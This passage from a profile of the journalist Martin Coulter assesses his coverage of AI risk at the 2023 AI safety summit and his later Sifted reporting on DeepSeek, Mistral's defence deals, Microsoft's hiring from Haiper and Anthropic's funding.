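Coulter's coverage became more sceptical as the summit went on. The first day's story, which The Japan Times lists under his name, also ran in The Daily Herald as *China, US and EU agree to work together on AI safety*. It opens with China's agreement to help manage AI risk, then notes that some executives and politicians saw AI as an existential threat. After the summit, Coulter and Sandle's *AI summit a start but global agreement a distant hope* (2023) focused on the rivalry behind the agreement. Attendees told them that the United States, the EU and China had each tried to assert dominance. Bruno Le Maire, the French economy minister, warned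 against "one single country" having all the technology and companies, and the European Commission's Vera Jourova said she had come "to sell our AI Act". The United States announced its own AI safety institute just after Britain did.

China played a smaller part than the first day's headline implied. Coulter and Sandle reported that its vice-minister attended a ministerial roundtable on the second day but none of the public events. They did not mention a second agreement, on safety testing, which would have been stronger evidence. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and ten companies as participants, but not China.

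Coulter and Sandle also covered the argument over present and future harms, describing a London speech in which the US vice-president, Kamala Harris, highlighted AI's short-term risks, "in contrast to the summit's focus on existential threats". They gave more space to open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. Bengio told Reuters that "bad actors" could misuse such systems, and Musk worried that they might eventually exceed human intelligence. Nobody in the article defends open-source AI, although Le Maire's complaint about concentrated power suggests one possible defence, that freely available models make other countries less dependent on a few American companies.

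### The balance between the two concerns

These stories cover both people who feared extinction and people who thought present harms mattered more, but not equally. Only the follow-up of 31 March puts the second group first. The others lead with a warning or an official agreement, and cover present harms in anything from a clause to a few paragraphs. This may reflect who was making announcements in 2023 as much as any choice by the reporters, and it does not show Coulter's own opinion.

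*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), which analysed news from 27 countries, offers a rough comparison. It found that outlets gave most attention to risks to society, followed by legal risks and risks to people's rights. Existential risks came second to last, ahead of only environmental ones. Coulter's stories about warnings discuss extinction much more, because the warnings were often about extinction. These stories are also a minority of his known AI stories, so they can't show that he gave existential risk more attention than other reporters did.

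A second study, *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), is closer to the period. It found that the share of articles containing language associated with danger, such as "risk", "harm" and "safe", rose from 37.7% before ChatGPT's release to 44.8% after it. This method doesn't distinguish fear of extinction from concern about biased software, and it might also count a reassuring article about safe AI. The researchers also noticed that journalists were referring more often to "AI risks" without explaining which ones they meant. The Reuters headline of 29 March, which referred to "risks to society", fits that description. Coulter's follow-up two days later was more specific, because Mitchell and Dori-Hacohen were objecting to the letter's choice of risks.

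## His move to Sifted and what he has covered since

On 2 January 2025, Coulter announced on Bluesky that he would start as Sifted's news editor the following week. He called the publication "a must-read for founders and investors across Europe" and mentioned that the *Financial Times*, where he had first covered technology, backs it. Sifted has reporters in London, Paris and Berlin, and its newsletters cover AI and venture capital.

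Many of the people Sifted interviews are founders and investors, the same people it writes for. They know the startup market better than most outsiders, but they often have money at stake in what a reporter asks them about.

A correspondent mainly finds and writes stories, while a news editor helps decide which stories a team pursues, assigns them to reporters, and checks and edits the results. Coulter still writes, but his bylined stories show less of his work now than they did at Reuters, because he may have suggested or reshaped stories that carry only a reporter's name.

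Coulter reposts his colleagues' stories on Bluesky, so his feed can give the impression that he wrote them. One was a scoop that the German startup Black Forest Labs had stopped working with Elon Musk's company xAI on its chatbot, Grok. Another was about a London investment firm that had received more than £100 million of public money without competitive bidding. Coulter may have edited these stories, but the reposts don't show that he wrote them.

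He was still Sifted's news editor in June 2026. The latest dated story on his author page, from 10 June, lists the startup founders Sifted would send to win the football World Cup.

### DeepSeek and Europe's startups

Coulter had been at Sifted for about three weeks when the Chinese company DeepSeek upset the AI industry. It released a chatbot, R1, that seemed to rival the best American systems, and said the underlying language model had cost less than $6 million to develop. On 27 January 2025, the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value as investors wondered whether AI companies would need so many expensive chips.

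Sifted published two stories carrying Coulter's byline the next day. *DeepSeek gives Europe's AI startups a reality check* (2025) drew on more than a dozen founders and investors and listed Coulter last of its five authors. He shared the byline on *As DeepSeek upsets the market, investors take stock* (2025) with Kai Nicol-Schwarz and Miriam Partington. Neither article shows who interviewed whom.

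The people they quoted mostly agreed that the money would now be in products built on AI models. DeepSeek was offering R1 to developers for less than a tenth of the price of OpenAI's comparable models, which made it much cheaper to build a product on someone else's model. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, said the big business would be "building companies that use LLMs" (large language models) instead of building the models.

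This was bad news for Europeans who did build them. Nathan Benaich, who runs the London investment firm Air Street Capital, called them "the only real losers", because they had already struggled to stand out on price or performance. Adam Shuaib of the investment firm Episode 1 expected the cost of language models to fall to zero fairly soon, and thought many funds that had backed model makers would face "enormous write-offs".

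Jonas Andrulis, who ran the German model maker Aleph Alpha, was calmer. He said R1 was a great model but that it and Meta's next model would both be obsolete within 12 months. Rahul Tyagi, the founder of a quantum computing company, thought DeepSeek could give Europe confidence, but worried that fragmented funding and slow adoption would stop the continent from taking advantage.

More than a dozen interviews is a good number for a story produced so quickly, though the article names only five of the people interviewed. Most had an interest in the outcome. Andrulis had reason to play down a cheap competitor, and founders who buy access to models could expect lower bills. Andreas Goeldi, who called the news "very positive for Europe", is a partner at a firm that had invested in the translation company DeepL.

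The larger weakness was the cost figure. The first story attributed it to DeepSeek but then used it to raise the question of why OpenAI and others had needed so much money. Only the second story included a warning from Harry Law, an AI researcher at the University of Cambridge, that the figure "dramatically understates the true cost" because it leaves out labour and hardware. Anyone who read only the first story would have overestimated the cost gap between DeepSeek and its competitors.

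Law also expected spending on chips to rise, based on the Jevons paradox, the observation that total use of something may rise once it becomes cheaper or more efficient to use. His forecast has been much more accurate than Shuaib's. Investors later put far more money into the leading model makers, including the $65 billion for Anthropic that Coulter wrote about in 2026.

Benaich's prediction has a mixed record. A headline on Coulter's author page from around the start of June 2026 reports that Cohere, a Canadian model maker, had bought a second German AI startup weeks after its deal for Aleph Alpha. Aleph Alpha, Andrulis's old company, had therefore not lasted as an independent European competitor, although the sale doesn't show that DeepSeek was the cause. Mistral, a French company and Europe's best-known maker of general-purpose models, has done better, partly by selling to armed forces.

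### Mistral's defence contracts

Coulter posted a link to an exclusive about those sales on 10 February 2025. He wrote that Mistral was seeking defence contracts with governments across Europe and promoting the possible military uses of its technology. He said it already had links with the French defence ministry and was now approaching officials in Britain and Germany. He attributed this to "sources", without saying how many or where they worked. He also included an on-the-record remark from Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, that its models would be "instrumental" in developing new defence systems.

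Coulter probably wrote or co-wrote the story. He called it a "scoop" and posted it himself, whereas he usually shares colleagues' work by reposting their posts.

Mistral was open about its interest in defence. The same week, during an AI summit in Paris, it announced a partnership with Helsing, a German defence technology company. Anne Sraders, Coulter's colleague at Sifted, reported that the companies planned to develop models to help military equipment interpret its surroundings and communicate with operators. The main new information in the exclusive was therefore which governments Mistral was approaching.

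Defence accounted for 10 to 15 percent of Mistral's revenue by May 2026, according to AFP's *Mistral says would not interfere if its AI is used by defence* (2026). That supports the main claim that the company was serious about military customers. But the active contracts AFP listed were with France, Singapore and Luxembourg, so they don't show whether the approaches to Britain and Germany succeeded.

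Mensch also told AFP that decisions about how customers use the technology "are not our business". The AI Act, which Coulter had followed at Reuters, exempts AI systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it does not restrict that use either.

### Microsoft and the founders of Haiper

In March 2025 Coulter published another exclusive in Sifted, *Microsoft scoops up talent from AI video startup Haiper* (2025). It reported that Microsoft had hired both founders of Haiper, Yishu Miao and Ziyu Wang, and one of its machine learning researchers. Haiper was a London company whose app made short videos from written instructions. Miao and Wang had previously worked at DeepMind. They were joining Microsoft AI, the division run by Mustafa Suleyman. Coulter had written for Business Insider about Suleyman's treatment of staff at DeepMind.

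BeBeez, a financial news site, republished the article, crediting only Sifted. As with the Mistral story, the evidence that Coulter wrote it is his own post, which he marked "Excl".

The article cited two unnamed sources for the hirings, but public evidence strongly supports its central claim. Miao had announced his new job on LinkedIn. BusinessCloud, a British technology site, found that both founders had updated their profiles there, though the official company register still listed them as Haiper's directors.

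Coulter wrote in his post that Haiper had emerged with almost $20 million, which is about the total it had raised by then. The article's figure of $13.8 million is about the size of the latest funding round. BusinessCloud put the total at £15.1 million and the round at £10.8 million.

Sifted reported that Haiper had closed its consumer business in February and that its 20 or so remaining staff were moving towards a "B2C model". Sifted probably meant "B2B", selling to other businesses, because "B2C" means selling to consumers, which Haiper had just stopped doing. The detail about the new model came from a single unnamed source.

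The article compared the move with Microsoft's 2024 recruitment of staff from Inflection AI, Suleyman's previous company. In both cases, a large company could obtain much of a startup's expertise by hiring its leaders, without buying the business. However, Microsoft hired most of Inflection's employees and only three people from Haiper.

### Anthropic and the contest for staff in 2026

The founders who welcomed DeepSeek in January 2025 expected cheap models to help companies that build applications. By 2026, Coulter was discussing a threat to those companies from the model makers. In "Anthropic vs European AI", an episode of Sifted's *Startup Europe* podcast, his colleague Freya Pratty asked him about Anthropic's growing influence on European technology.

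Anthropic had released products that competed directly with Lovable, a Swedish startup whose users make software by describing what they want, and Legora, a Swedish company that sells AI tools to lawyers. The episode discussed how well a business can defend itself if it depends on another company's model. The supplier may sell a similar product, and a lower price for the model doesn't remove that risk. Wolf's advice to build companies that use language models looked less safe than it had a year earlier.

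Coulter and Pratty also discussed European financial technology companies' efforts to get access to Anthropic's model Mythos, and a possible deal between Anthropic and Fractile, a chip company that grew out of the University of Oxford. Anthropic competed with some European startups, but others wanted it as a supplier or customer.

Anthropic's size made the competition very unequal. Coulter's story about its latest funding appeared around the start of June 2026 under the headline "Anthropic's $65bn round begs the question: 'Is Europe cooked?'" The inner quotation marks present the question as somebody's words, not as Coulter's verdict. Hammond reported in *Anthropic finalises $65bn funding deal to surpass OpenAI's valuation* that the deal valued the company at $965 billion, nearly three times its previous valuation and more than OpenAI's.

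Another of his headlines that month reported that London's "AI talent war" was getting fiercer as Cursor, an American company that makes a tool for programmers, and the Swedish companies Legora and Lovable expanded there. The Next Web's *US AI giants are colonising London* described the same contest and blamed American companies for driving up the cost of the staff that British startups need. Anthropic had taken offices for 800 people, about four times the number it employed in the city. Coulter's headline complicates that account a little, because British startups were also competing for staff with other European companies.

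### How his subjects have changed

In June 2026, Coulter's author page on Sifted listed nine stories. Four are about funding: Anthropic's round, a record investment in the robot maker Neura, $150 million for the software company Factorial, and a smaller sum for two former employees of the bank Revolut. Two are about company sales, including an interview with a founder who made a fortune from leftover fish skins. The other three cover London hiring, a campaign to promote European technology, and the World Cup.

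None of the nine headlines mentions a law, a regulator or a danger from AI. Of the 19 Reuters stories that The Japan Times and Insurance Journal listed, 13 concerned technology regulation or AI risk. The comparison is rough because the dated Sifted headlines cover only 1 to 10 June 2026, while the Reuters stories span 20 months. Still, his stories from early 2025 fit the same pattern. His DeepSeek story was about business strategy, his Mistral story about sales and his Haiper story about recruitment. In some ways he has returned to the kind of work he did at Business Insider, where he wrote about startup funding and managers leaving Google Cloud.

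Coulter now covers politics mainly through what founders and investors want from it, whereas at Reuters he more often started with the people writing the rules. In January 2025 he shared a Sifted story about how Musk's role in the White House had inspired European technology leaders to get involved in policy. Some were attending private meetings or giving money to political parties. Musk's admirers wanted the EU to have its own version of DOGE, his cost-cutting office in the US government, while his opponents were fighting groups he had endorsed, such as the far-right German party AfD.

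### What he has said in his own voice

Coulter has appeared at SXSW London in 2025 and 2026. In 2025 the festival listed him for a 25-minute session called "Driving the AI revolution in Europe, India & beyond" and for another on sustainable communities. His 2026 session was also 25 minutes long, but his festival profile gave no title for it. The festival didn't specify his role in any of the three sessions. Journalists at such events often moderate instead of arguing a position, so the session titles don't reveal his views.

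The podcast is closer to his own voice, because he was there to answer questions, though he appeared as a journalist explaining the news.

His posts about AI mostly promote articles, and he doesn't give his own view on AI risk or regulation in any of them. He wrote, for example, that DeepSeek's rise had raised questions about why OpenAI needed so much cash, which repeated a sentence from the story almost word for word. He has also used the account to support a cause unrelated to AI, a petition to save the Prince Charles Cinema in London's West End.
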